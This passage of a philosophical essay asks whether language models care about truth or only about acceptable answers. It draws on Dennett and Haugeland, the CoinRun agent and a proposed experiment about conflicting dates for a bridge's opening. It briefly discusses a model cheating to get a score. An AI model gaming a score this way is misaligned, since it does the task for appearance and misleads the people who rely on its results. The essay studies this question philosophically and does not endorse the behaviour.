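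Saying that the model "really" wanted the score doesn't settle this. The CoinRun agent behaved as if it wanted to go right, and Haugeland would say that it wasn't committed to going right either. Cheating also doesn't show that a system is indifferent to the task. A model that cheats could in principle be like a student who copies her neighbour's answers. She usually knows the difference between solving a problem and appearing to, and she may feel bad about it. The model could also be like a bird that eats a butterfly-shaped sweet and doesn't know of any such difference.

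A better test would give the same score whether or not the system is right about the object. Suppose we ask a model when a certain bridge opened and give it five documents. The date is 1931 in four of them and 1932 in the fifth, and we tell the model that we will accept either answer. The four copied their date from one inaccurate guidebook, while the fifth is a report by the engineer who opened the bridge. A system that only needs an acceptable answer can give either date immediately. One that judges the documents by whether they are right about the bridge would investigate the disagreement, trace the four back to the guidebook, and settle on 1932. We could then see whether it also corrected an earlier answer that we had already accepted.

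Even a good result would be harder to interpret than the same result in an ape, because an ape that searches a box for a missing nut hasn't learned to do so from human writing. A language model has learned from millions of pages by people who checked their sources, noticed contradictions and admitted their mistakes, so it might reproduce what they do without sharing their reasons. For Dennett, if the model did this well enough, even in unfamiliar cases, there would be nothing more to having those reasons. Haugeland would want to know whether the model would still give up a comfortable answer when neither its training nor its users gave it any reason to. It is difficult to design an experiment in which we could be sure that neither did.
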